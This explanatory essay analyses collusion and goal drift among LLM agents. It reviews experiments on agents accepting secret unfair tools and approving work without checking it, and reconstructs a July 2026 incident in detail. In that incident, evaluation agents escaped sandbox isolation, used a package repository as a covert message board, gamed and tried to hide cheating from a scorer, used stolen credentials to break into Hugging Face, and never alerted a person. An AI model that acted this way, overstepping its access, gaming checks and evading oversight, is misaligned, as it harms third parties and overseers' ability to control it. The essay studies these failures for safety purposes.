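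Coalitions did more harm when they included an agent that controlled something the others needed. In a simulation of hospitals, departments scheduled patients while one agent, the provisioner, distributed supplies. When prompted to harm the whole system even if it hurt them too, coalitions with the provisioner raised overall regret from a normal level of 0.04 to 0.09 to between 0.16 and 0.3. Coalitions of only departments had fewer ways to interfere, and on Kimi K2 they did little harm, with a regret of 0.07. The provisioner's position resembles Search's when Search runs the scheduler, but the provisioner's allies shared a goal and had nothing to bargain over.

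In these tests, the agents made a single round of decisions and mostly ran on the same model. The researchers knew which agents belonged to each coalition because they had chosen them. An engineer looking for an alliance in a running system would first have to guess which agents were in it.

### An offer of an unfair advantage

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) let agents choose whether to accept a secret tool, whereas the agents in the private-channel test were given the channel without being asked. The tool was either a private channel or a strategic hint, and they told the agent that the tool was unfair to other players. An agent that accepted had to choose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed.

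The offers came in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, a player puts down cards and claims that they match a target card, and only the next player may challenge the claim. Two allies can tell each other what cards they hold and leave each other's bluffs unchallenged. In Cleanup, players pick apples beside a river, and the apples stop growing if nobody cleans the river. A player can also freeze a neighbour for five steps, so two allies can agree to freeze only the others.

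Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools, a private channel and a hint, at least 98% of the time, often while acknowledging that the tools were unfair. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer. But when the wording didn't mention the unfairness, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the private channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hint 49% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted under neutral wording.

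Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not have refused out of concern for fairness, since it also refused every offer of two similar tools that were openly available to all players on equal terms. Qwen2.5-72B accepted those offers every time. A refusal in such a test may be only a response to something in the wording.

GPT-4.1 accepted the hint in every trial, but only 3% of its offers led to an active alliance, because it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time and Claude refused. The choice of partner may have had little to do with strategy. In Liar's Bar, an ally is most useful in the seat that can challenge you, but the prompt for the offers didn't say who sat where.

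Some models behaved differently when Zeng and Rudzicz removed the explicit instruction to maximise survival and points. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell to 24%. GPT-4.1 still accepted the private channel every time, and all eight models with openly available weights behaved as before.

Once the tools were active, alliance members coordinated against the others, and the gap in scores persisted. But these gameplay tests used only four small models and three random seeds. The hint for Liar's Bar also told allies to challenge the other players and not each other, so agents that followed it were carrying out the researchers' plan. The study is better evidence that models will join a proposed alliance than that they would think of one themselves.

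### Approving work without checking it

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang had two agents work through ten rounds, with no secret tool and no rivalry set up between them. In each round, both agents solved their own task, exchanged messages, and then accepted or rejected the other's work. An agent was allowed to accept only after receiving its partner's complete work log. But the logs were typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and the messages could hold at most about 1,000 characters in total, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject every time. Luo, Fu and colleagues reran the experiment with the same prompts and tasks in *PROVE* (2026), and also analysed the records that Shi, Zhang and Yang had released.

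The scoring gives agents an incentive to break the rule. Both agents receive 10 points for every verdict that matches whether the work was correct. If the partner's work is correct with probability $p$, accepting it earns $10p$ points on average and rejecting it earns $10(1-p)$. In the rerun, agents on Qwen3.6-27B solved 87% of their tasks, so accepting unseen work was worth 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it, as the rule requires, was worth 1.3. More competent agents therefore lose more points by keeping the rule.

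Luo and colleagues report that, in the original experiment, agents began to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of sequences across ten models. The models differed widely. In the ten sequences Luo and colleagues used for comparison, both agents accepted without the log in 14% of rounds with Gemma 4 31B, 41% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 82% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 85% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Bigger or newer models did not consistently follow the rule more often.

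The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports that Shi, Zhang and Yang found three paths to this behaviour, roughly negotiated, learned and parallel coordination. Agents running Gemini 3.7 Flash openly agreed to accept each other's work in 90% of attempts. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the most common path, at 62.5%, was for one agent to break the rule and earn the reward, and for the other to follow. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents decided to ignore the rule without discussing it in 68% of cases. If these figures are right, the same incentive led to explicit agreement between agents on some models but not on others.

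After each round, each agent wrote a short private reflection that it could read later. Luo and colleagues found that 98 of 100 Qwen3.6-27B agents wrote a reflection that loosened the rule before they first accepted without the log. One agent wrote that it should not automatically reject when the log was missing. Agents that were still rejecting accepted in their next verdict 63.8% of the time after a reflection that loosened the rule and 11.4% of the time after any other reflection. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and zero.

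The newspaper says that collusion disappeared when the researchers erased the agents' memory, while Luo and colleagues say only that restricting the history reduces collusion. Either way, the agents learned to break the rule, but it is less clear that they learned to cooperate with each other.

The agents did not need to form an alliance under this scoring. Whatever verdict its partner gives, an agent scores 7.4 points more on average by accepting unseen work than by rejecting it. It therefore does not have to return a favour or worry about betrayal, unlike two components that agree to make modest claims and are each tempted to cheat. Two agents would accept each other's work even if neither considered the other's interests.

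A test with mixed pairs supports this reading. Luo and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.6-27B to follow the rule and paired it with the untrained version. The trained agent accepted work without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts, so the untrained agent got almost nothing in return for its leniency. The untrained agent still accepted work without the log 69% of the time, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also untrained, a difference well within chance. Luo and colleagues also cite Joshua Cahyono, who found that such agents kept accepting unverified work after he replaced the partner and removed the incentive.

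For Qwen3.6-27B, "collusion" looks more like two agents breaking the same rule for the same reason than like an alliance. Gemini 3.7 Flash may be different because its agents make open agreements, but nobody has reported whether they would stop accepting if a partner broke the deal.

Points don't fully explain the agents' behavior either. Rzeczpospolita reports that collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero when Shi, Zhang and Yang rewarded the agents simply for accepting. An agent that cared only about points would have accepted more often. The newspaper's explanation is that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify it by the higher aim of judging the work correctly. This fits the agents' reflections, in which they often treat the rule as a clumsy means to an accurate verdict. Alternatively, a reward for accepting anything may have looked so much like a test of honesty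 that the agents became more careful.

The harm was smaller than a reader might expect from the word "collusion", because most of the work was correct. In the rerun, 10.5% of the untrained agents' verdicts approved incorrect work when the log couldn't get through. But the check exists to catch those errors, and a team that approves everything will miss them however good its members are.

### What the researchers supplied

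Each experiment gave its agents some of the conditions for an alliance, so it can't show that agents would create those conditions on their own.

| Study | What the researchers supplied | What the agents decided |
|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | A contest with one winner, private channels, freedom to break promises | Whom to approach, what to offer, whether to keep a deal |
| *TerraLingua* | Scarce food, short lives, messages, lasting records | How to organise themselves |
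| Nakamura and colleagues, neutral prompt | A private channel for two agents | Whether to use it against the others |
| Nakamura and colleagues, collusive prompt | A private channel and the aim of helping only the pair | How to pursue that aim |
| Zeng and Rudzicz | A contest, a secret tool, an invitation to ally | Whether to accept, and with whom |
| Shi, Zhang and Yang | A reward that conflicts with a rule, messages, memory | Whether to break the rule, and whether to discuss it |

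The neutral test by Nakamura and colleagues comes closest to testing whether an alliance would arise unprompted within a cooperative team. The agents planned more in private, but their actions did not reliably change. However, the test ended after one round, with a single decision, so it would have missed an alliance that takes longer to develop. The agents that learned to approve unseen work over repeated rounds never did so in the first round, and most needed several.

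Scarcity plays only a small part in this evidence. Territory was scarce in the contest for regions, and food was scarce on the grid, but none of the reported comparisons varied only the amount of either. In the game of mutual checking, only message space was scarce, which mattered because it made the rule impossible to satisfy, not because the agents competed for it.

The researchers also gave all these agents their means of communication. In the July 2026 incident, agents that were meant to be isolated from one another created their own by using a package repository as a message board.

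## What did the agents in the Hugging Face incident do together?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software by giving tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of 898 security exercises. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents. Its task was to break into a target program using only the vulnerability named in its instructions and obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

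*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs these events from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. The two accounts aren't fully independent, because OpenAI gave the investigators their data, could redact non-public information, and drew on their work for its own report.

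The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the incident. The model made errors they missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that it may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was, and they can't rule out that it misled them. The figure of 1,200 agents is close to the number of transcripts that a simple text search found, but the figure of 700 attackers depends on the model's reading of those transcripts.

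### A message board for impossible tasks

Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited with the named vulnerability. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. On average, each of these unsolved tasks therefore came up about 47 times as often as each of the others.

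Agents that got stuck began to explore the few systems they could reach. They all installed software from the same package repository, where some noticed traces of other agents' requests. Late on July 8, one agent decided that its task was impossible and left a message in the repository asking for ideas. It named itself PHASEONE10841, after the task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

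Agents had left messages like this before, and OpenAI traced the first to May 12, when an agent in training asked others to upload a file it needed. OpenAI says agents are meant to stay isolated in most training and evaluation settings, but some can delegate work to other agents and communicate with them. OpenAI believes its models generalised from this official collaboration to improvised forms, which training then reinforced. On June 27, its staff linked unusual network activity to agents using the repository as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI replaced the repository on July 6, which erased the old messages, but agents were exchanging messages again within a day of the first new runs.

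### From passing a test to attacking a company

OpenAI had given the agents the goal of passing the task. Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours they had developed a universal cheat, a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking into the target. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. This gave them a second goal, to satisfy the scorer.

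The belief was false, because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out, so even as a way to cheat, everything they did afterwards to satisfy the scorer was unnecessary.

The agents first tried to learn how the scorer worked so that they could satisfy it. Hundreds joined projects to investigate the grading process or to replace the target programs with versions they could solve. They also tried to hide how they had obtained their answers, mostly from the automated scorer and rarely from people.

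Agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of earlier runs there, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On July 9, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset on the site and asked whether anyone had login credentials. The next day, an agent called 38148c found credentials on the internet and shared them (two sets according to Wijk and colleagues, 14 according to OpenAI). Early on July 11, the same agent found a way to read private data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to join in. Agents eventually ran their own code on 41 of the worker processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

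The two reports differ on the main motive. OpenAI says that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think that most wanted information about the scorer. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
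| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting a target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model chose one main reason for each agent, which was to understand or reach the scorer for about 60% and to get solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues didn't check the labels closely, and they consider the two motives hard to separate. The record of an earlier run could contain both a solution and clues about the scoring. Still, their explanation makes more sense for agents that already thought their task was impossible, since they had little reason to expect a solution.

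Many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help. JAN183411, which first managed to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and then coordinated much of the attack, thought that logs of earlier attempts might contain something new even if every attempt had failed. The agents' widespread interest in infrastructure and credentials also fits instrumental convergence, since both are useful for many goals.

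### Dividing the work

About ten hours after the first message on the board, a second agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 arrived. It had a much larger budget left, so PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and let it take over the research. Instead of doing everything itself, the second agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Its share was nearer 20% on July 9 and had fallen to about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators were directing the attack. These estimates are rough because they combine two ways of identifying an assignment. Agents also passed parts of their work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that could be traced back to the successor. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about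 15% to 50%.

The successor was therefore influential but far from in sole control. It was trying to find out whether Hugging Face's systems also ran the ExploitGym targets, and it seemed to disengage from the attack when agents found no connection. By then, JAN183411 and others were assigning attackers to separate lines of work.

The agents developed rules to avoid interfering with one another. An agent could own a shared file or system, use HOLD to tell others to wait, or use VETO to block a proposal. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. Another agent had a copy but hesitated because only the owner was supposed to make changes. It looked for a precedent and announced a countdown. When nobody objected, it restored the file, and the owner later thanked it.

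The rules often worked less well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. Another found that someone had changed its work despite a HOLD and suspected that whoever did it was reckless or malicious.

A veto could also stop an agent on ethical grounds. One agent considered emailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, and asked the others for their consent. 38148c vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. 38148c was apparently the same agent that had found the credentials and the way into Hugging Face.

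Some conventions spread only after several attempts. An agent created the first personal mailbox on July 9, but nobody posted in it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had become too crowded. Others gradually copied it. On July 13, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents started signing messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. Agents that were late to discover the board also adopted the practice.

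### Volunteers for risky experiments

Some experiments could ruin the run of the agent that carried them out. The successor had long-running agents act as recruiters, persuading agents with little budget left to volunteer. For example, a volunteer could arrange for information about the scoring to reach the board after the volunteer had submitted its answer and stopped running. It would never see the result, and a mistake might make the scoring fail. One volunteer, with help from about half a dozen others, revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

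Recruiters could appeal to agents that thought they had little to lose. Many agents had already seen the flag they were supposed to obtain and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it, so they called themselves "poisoned". One such agent promised to test whether disabling its target program would bring up a replacement, then tried to delay for two hours. A recruiter reminded it that it was poisoned, said the result could save hundreds of others, and asked it to honour its commitment. The agent seemed to agree, but Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it carried out the test. Because OpenAI didn't check how agents had obtained their flags, these volunteers probably gave up a real chance to pass.

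On July 9 an agent called 53927 agreed to try to force a reset of its environment and promised to report back. It never did, and its transcript ends just after the experiment. Within ten minutes other agents were warning one another not to repeat the test.

At least one agent, 49903, was unwilling to take such risks. It had first proposed the experiments on the scorer, but it removed its own shortly before submitting its answer. It reasoned that the method it wanted to test could help in less than 5% of cases, while the risk to its result might be more than 20%.

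### Why they helped

Self-interest explains part of this cooperation. A general way to satisfy the scorer would help every agent, and one agent's success would take nothing from the others. But each agent would do best if others did the risky work and then shared the result. A similar incentive undermined the large groups that Willis and colleagues simulated. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding in a group of about 1,200 agents, although the agents did prefer work that would also help with their own tasks.

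Explicit bargains were rare. In one, an agent offered to run a process that might help another get its target replaced, if the other did the same. Most agents simply posted what they had found. In their reasoning, they often mentioned helping "peers" or the "collective", sometimes while acknowledging that they would gain nothing. One volunteer described its experiment as altruistic, and another reasoned that it should obey the collective.

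Training could have produced this behaviour without the agents calculating any mutual benefit. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, among other things. The agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions. Shared training would also have made it easier for them to understand one another, and Wijk and colleagues often saw agents immediately grasp messages that seemed too cryptic to make sense on their own. But the researchers did not investigate how training had shaped the behaviour.

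The participation of some agents may also have encouraged others to join the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, though some perhaps only briefly. Agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. One refused to join, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but continued to use stolen credentials. A third agent justified carrying on partly by what the others were doing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

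No agent tried to alert a person, and GPT-5.6 Sol found only three to six that considered it. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and another saw no user to notify. Some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead, as though the other agents were the proper authority.

### Why the activity fell

Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time. By early that morning, all 11 agents that GPT-5.6 Sol identified as the main coordinators of the attack were gone. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs, because the agents hadn't mentioned any time when many budgets would run out together.

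Activity on the board fell sharply. The attack had also produced little that would help with the scorer, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13. That day, agents returned to OpenAI's package repository and gained administrator access to it, with a new coordinator directing some of the work. The group could still organise work without its earlier leaders, but on a smaller scale.

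The fall in activity is weak evidence about whether such alliances are stable, because most members probably stopped when something ended their runs, not because they had a better offer. We also cannot separate the effect of losing the coordinators from the effect of losing so many other agents at once.

### Did competition bring them together?

The agents developed new sub-goals and formed a large alliance, but competition for a scarce resource doesn't seem to have caused either. They faced the same obstacle, and each had its own budget. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the message board. If a shortage of compute had driven them together, we might expect the opposite, although agents that ran for longer also had more time to find the board. A small budget mattered mainly after an agent had joined, because it made the agent a target for recruiters.

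The agents showed small signs of rivalry. They clashed over shared files, and one considered keeping a method to itself until it had read the data it wanted, because many others using the method might prompt a fix. These conflicts arose after the agents had started working side by side, so they can't explain why the alliance formed.

Having no prize to divide also helps explain why the alliance grew far beyond the small coalitions Riker predicted. A way to satisfy the scorer would work for any number of agents, so every newcomer could help without reducing what the others gained. For the same reason, no subgroup could gain by excluding the rest, the way a pair can in the voting game.

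A more likely cause is persistence learned in training combined with impossible tasks. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the research model, its models increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and were sometimes rewarded for it. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software gained access to the original and copied it. Reinforcement may therefore have taught the agents to look for forbidden routes, while planning led them from one sub-goal to the next.

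How engineers set up the agents also matters. In a test OpenAI designed after the incident, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the software and system prompt used in OpenAI's products. These results are preliminary. They also don't show how much the software and the prompt each contributed, because OpenAI changed both together.

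The agents had the same kind of directive and worked on separate tasks, unlike Search, Check and Write, which have different directives and work on a single answer. OpenAI wanted the evaluation as a whole to measure what a model could do by exploiting the named vulnerabilities. The agents undermined that purpose by working together to cheat, so their alliance was collusion. They also broke their own instructions, so we can't tell from the incident whether a system can go astray while its components follow their instructions.

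## Can the whole drift while every component keeps its directive?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke their instructions, but the research assistant's answers got worse while every component followed its directive. Any of three failures could explain that decline.

A component's goal may have changed. Search's prompt still tells it to find relevant sources, but it may now pursue something else, such as a long list. Or the balance between the components may have changed, for instance because Search and Write now settle matters that Check used to decide. It's also possible that the directives were never enough to achieve the design intent and nobody noticed until conditions changed. Suppose Check can examine 20 claims an hour. If the drafts produced each hour contain 15, it examines them all. If users start asking harder questions and the drafts contain 30, ten claims an hour go out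 unexamined, though every component works as before. Strictly speaking, this isn't goal drift, because the gap was there from the start.

The engineer could begin by giving each component the questions it handled well a month ago, since a component whose goal has changed may now handle them differently. If every component still handles them well, she could restore the old shares of compute and the old channels between components. If the system's answers then recover, the change in compute or channels caused the drift, and if they don't, the directives probably had a gap. But testing components separately can mislead, because some agents behave differently when they can see what others have chosen.

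### A majority that goes in circles

The balance can keep changing even if no component ever changes its mind. Suppose the components vote on three policies for the assistant, and each ranks them according to its directive:

| Component | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Deep search | Verification | Quick answers |
| Check | Verification | Quick answers | Deep search |
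| Write | Quick answers | Deep search | Verification |

Search and Write both prefer deep search to verification. Search and Check prefer verification to quick answers, while Check and Write prefer quick answers to deep search. Whatever the current policy is, two components can therefore agree on a different one:

| Current policy | Alliance against it | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Search and Write | Deep search |
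| Deep search | Check and Write | Quick answers |
| Quick answers | Search and Check | Verification |

The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. An observer might conclude that the assistant's goal was thoroughness and, an hour later, that it was speed. Each conclusion would describe the alliance in control at the time. As with the empty core, two components can always overturn the current arrangement, but here they are choosing a policy rather than dividing compute.

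The cycle wastes resources. If each change of policy uses 3 units of compute, the assistant uses 9 units to return to where it began. The cycle also gives power to whoever decides the order of the votes. If the components vote between two policies and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins. Check can therefore get verification by putting the vote between deep search and quick answers first.

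A system that keeps cycling between policies has no lasting goal, so it hasn't drifted in the sense of a lasting change. It drifts if the cycle stops at a policy the designers didn't want, which can happen when switching becomes harder or when one component controls the agenda.

Cycles occur only with a particular pattern of disagreement. Three components can rank three policies in $6^3=216$ combinations, and only 12 of these produce a cycle, a chance of about 5.6% if the rankings were random. Real directives aren't random, so this figure is only a rough guide to how often designers should expect a cycle.

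### Vetoes and contracts

Majority voting makes the assistant too easy to change, while requiring everyone's agreement makes it too hard. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee that changes its pizza order only if every member approves. One member wants pepperoni and another wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever it already has. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning that it prefers neither topping to the other but, unlike an indifferent committee, is unwilling to swap them.

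Suppose Write can veto any slower policy and Check can veto any less careful one. The assistant then keeps whatever checking time it starts with, whether one minute or five. Two assistants with identical components could therefore appear to have different goals because they started with different checking times. The vetoes would protect a good policy from drift but also let one component keep a bad policy in place.

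Wentworth's main example is a financial market. How a market responds to a price depends on which traders have become wealthy, which an observer can't tell from prices alone. The research assistant could have a similar hidden history if its components build up credit, as the rules do in Holland's bucket brigade. Two assistants with the same directives might then choose different policies for the same question because their components hold different balances of credit.

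He also argues that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. That makes the committee a very general way to describe behaviour, but also means behaviour alone can't show that a system really contains several agents.

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind about whether such committees would last. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that members with vetoes can often do better by signing a contract. For example, Write and Check might have three ways to check a draft:

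| Method | Value to Write | Value to Check |
|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 2 | 1 |
| New tool | 3 | 2 |
| Full review | 1 | 3 |

Write and Check both prefer the new tool to the old one. But suppose that only one change is possible each day. From the old tool the assistant can move only to a full review, which Write vetoes. From a full review it can move only to the new tool, which Check vetoes. If the assistant starts half its days with the old tool and half with a full review, it stays with the method it started with, and the average value is 1.5 for Write and 2 for Check.

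Now they agree in advance not to use either veto. Days that start with the old tool end with a full review, and days that start with a full review end with the new tool. The number of full reviews stays the same, while the new tool replaces the old one. The average rises to 2 for Write and 2.5 for Check.

The numbers won't always balance exactly. If 40% of days start with the old tool and 60% with a full review, Check would lose too many full reviews if it gave up its veto with certainty. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. Check gives up its veto with probability 2/3, which keeps full reviews at 60% of days and replaces the old tool with the new one on the other 40%.

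The contract gives the pair a complete ranking, at least on days when both vetoes are off, with the new tool first, the full review second and the old tool last. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that components have an incentive to keep making such contracts until they act like one agent with one utility function, a scale that ranks every outcome.

This requires that components can bind themselves, look ahead, and agree about how often each change will become possible, and that their bargaining doesn't break down. Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as an intuitive sketch, not a rigorous proof, and acknowledge that most economists deny that real markets behave like a single agent. If the argument holds for markets, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts, and it isn't obvious why nobody has.

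Even if the argument is right, the resulting goal belongs to the parties that made the contract, and the users and designers weren't among them. A contract between Write and Check would end their deadlock, but it could make the assistant better at pursuing a goal that leaves out something the designers wanted.

### Changing weights

If components agree on how likely each outcome is, Harsanyi's theorem implies that an efficient contract between them maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. The theorem assumes that each component maximises its expected utility. It doesn't determine the weights or give the components a reason to report their utilities honestly.

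Fixed weights can stop the majority cycle, but very small differences between them may decide which policy wins. Suppose each component values its first choice at 2, its second at 1 and its third at 0. With every weight at 1, each policy scores 3. If Search's weight rises to 1.1, deep search scores 3.2, verification 3.1 and quick answers 3.0. An engineer might consider that adjustment trivial, but it would give the assistant a clear and lasting preference for deep search.

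If the components disagree about what is likely, the weights on their goals can change even under an efficient contract. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* shows that each party's weight should grow or shrink according to how well its beliefs predict what the system observes. For example, Search might expect 80% of questions to be hard while Write expects 40%, with both starting at equal weights. Each hard question multiplies the ratio of Search's weight to Write's by $0.8/0.4=2$, and each easy one multiplies it by $0.2/0.6=1/3$. After three hard questions in a row, Search's goal counts eight times as much as Write's.

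Both could accept these terms in advance, as they would a bet, because each expects its own predictions to be better. The assistant's priorities then change while its components keep the same goals, and the change is efficient by the components' own standards when they agreed to the terms. The designers may still dislike it, because good predictions about hard questions don't make Search's goal more important to users.

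The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed treating an agent as a coalition of parts with their own goals, and studying what gives those parts a reason to keep cooperating. He calls this coalitional agency. Unlike Wentworth and Lorell, he doesn't assume that the parts eventually merge into one utility function. The idea applies only if the parts are distinct enough to have interests, which is plausible for a team of language-model agents but much more speculative for a single network. It is so far an outline for a theory, and it doesn't predict which coalition will form or what it will pursue.

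### One component's goal takes over

A change in balance could also reinforce itself. In *App. G* of his textbook, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warns that conflict between the goals of an AI system's parts may keep the system from behaving as a unified agent. The conflict could end in goal subordination, in which one part's goal comes to direct the others.

Suppose each component starts with a third of the compute, and credit for good answers determines the next hour's shares. Search gets slightly too much credit, so the ratio of its share to the others' combined share grows by 5% an hour. The ratio starts at 1/2, and after $n$ hours it is $0.5\times1.05^n$. In the 43rd hour it passes 4, which means Search has more than 80% of the compute. If Check and Write divide the rest equally, each has less than a third of what it started with. Check still removes false claims, but only from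 the part of the draft it has time to read, and in practice the assistant's main purpose is now to find sources.

This depends on small advantages adding up without anyone resetting the shares. If Search needed only five sources, it would have no use for most of the extra compute, and if the allocation rule guaranteed Check a minimum, Search would stop growing once Check was down to that minimum. Conflict may also limit the damage, because a system whose parts work against one another may be too disorganised to pursue any unwanted goal effectively, whereas a subordinated system could be quite good at it.

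### Goals that belong to the group

In each of these cases, the group ended up serving some component's goal or a compromise between several. Hammond and colleagues consider a group with a goal that none of its members has. In a passage reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Emergent Goals*, they imagine moderation bots on a large social network, each programmed only to increase engagement or to filter out content that users dislike. Together, the bots could still subtly but systematically manipulate users' political views.

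No bot in this hypothetical example needs to change its goal or make a deal. The directives leave out the effect on politics. Critics might reasonably ask why we should call that effect a goal. On their view, the components' choices settle into an equilibrium. Calling a bad equilibrium "the system's goal" would describe the same thing twice and wrongly suggest a second agent in addition to the components.

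The critics are right about many cases, including the vetoes. Once we know what Write and Check can block, ascribing a goal of "keeping things as they are" doesn't help us predict anything more. But Dennett's approach suggests that a collective goal would be worth ascribing if it improved our predictions. Suppose engineers change the format that lets Search's passages skip Check. If the answers improve, the old equilibrium explained the whole problem. If Search and Write find another way around Check, and then a third after the engineers block that one, "this assistant avoids checking" predicts more than a list of the known routes. The corresponding test for the moderation bots would be whether they kept pushing users' views in the same direction when this no longer increased engagement.

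The choice of description affects the remedy. Engineers may be able to remove an equilibrium by changing one incentive, but a group that keeps finding new routes to the same result requires a broader change. The harm is the same either way, since an assistant stuck in a bad equilibrium still departs from the design intent.

### Can a shared goal disappear?

If all three components are working toward correct answers, it seems impossible for the whole system to stop doing so, because there is no point at which the goal could get lost. By this reasoning, if the answers get worse anyway, some component must have been badly designed.

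Components can share a goal and also have goals of their own. Suppose each of three components gives equal weight to the quality of the answer and to its own score. By taking ten units away from checking, a component raises its own score by 5 and lowers the quality by 3. If only one component does this, it ends up 2 points better off by its own standards. If all three do it, each component's score rises by 5 but quality falls by 9, so each ends up 4 points worse off. Every component still gives quality the same weight, and all three would be better off under an agreement to leave the checking alone.

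The objection still has some force, because the problem comes partly from what the components value. A component that gave quality more than 5/3 the weight of its own score would leave the compute with Check. A component that wanted good answers might also warn the designers, but only if it could see the effect on the whole system and had a way to report it. In the July incident, a few agents considered alerting a person, but none tried.

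Components with no private goals can still get stuck. Suppose Search could send its sources in a new format that makes checking easier, but only if Check also changes how it reads them. The answers are worth 10 if both change, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. Although both components share the same goal, neither can improve the answers by changing alone. Communication should solve this easily, so this case is less worrying than the one with private scores.

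So a shared goal persists, but the group may serve it badly for a long time. The objection matters less for Search, Check and Write as designed, because their directives don't all include the goal of correct answers.

### Groups that lock in

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a group can stay in a state that its members would not choose from a neutral start. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, and each supported one of two opinions. One at a time, agents saw what every other agent supported and said which opinion they wanted to support. They had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to conform. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from immigration policy to cats and dogs.

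Let $m$ be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B, so that $m=0$ is an even split. The probability that an agent chooses A closely followed

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\big\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\big\}$$

Here $\beta$ is the pull of the majority and $h$ is the model's own bias towards A. The function $\tanh$ rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the probability rises from 0 to 1 as support for A grows. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field.

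The group settles when the agents' choices reproduce the split they see, which means $m=\tanh[\beta(m+h)]$. If $\beta$ is above 1 and the bias is weak enough, this equation has two stable solutions, one on each side. The second solution disappears when the size of $h$ exceeds

$$h_c=\sqrt{1-\frac1\beta}-\frac1\beta\,\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-\frac1\beta}$$

For example, with $\beta=2$ the limit is about 0.27. An agent with a bias of 0.2 would choose A about 69% of the time if the others were evenly split. Yet a group of such agents could settle with about 94% supporting B, because each sees a large majority for B and follows it.

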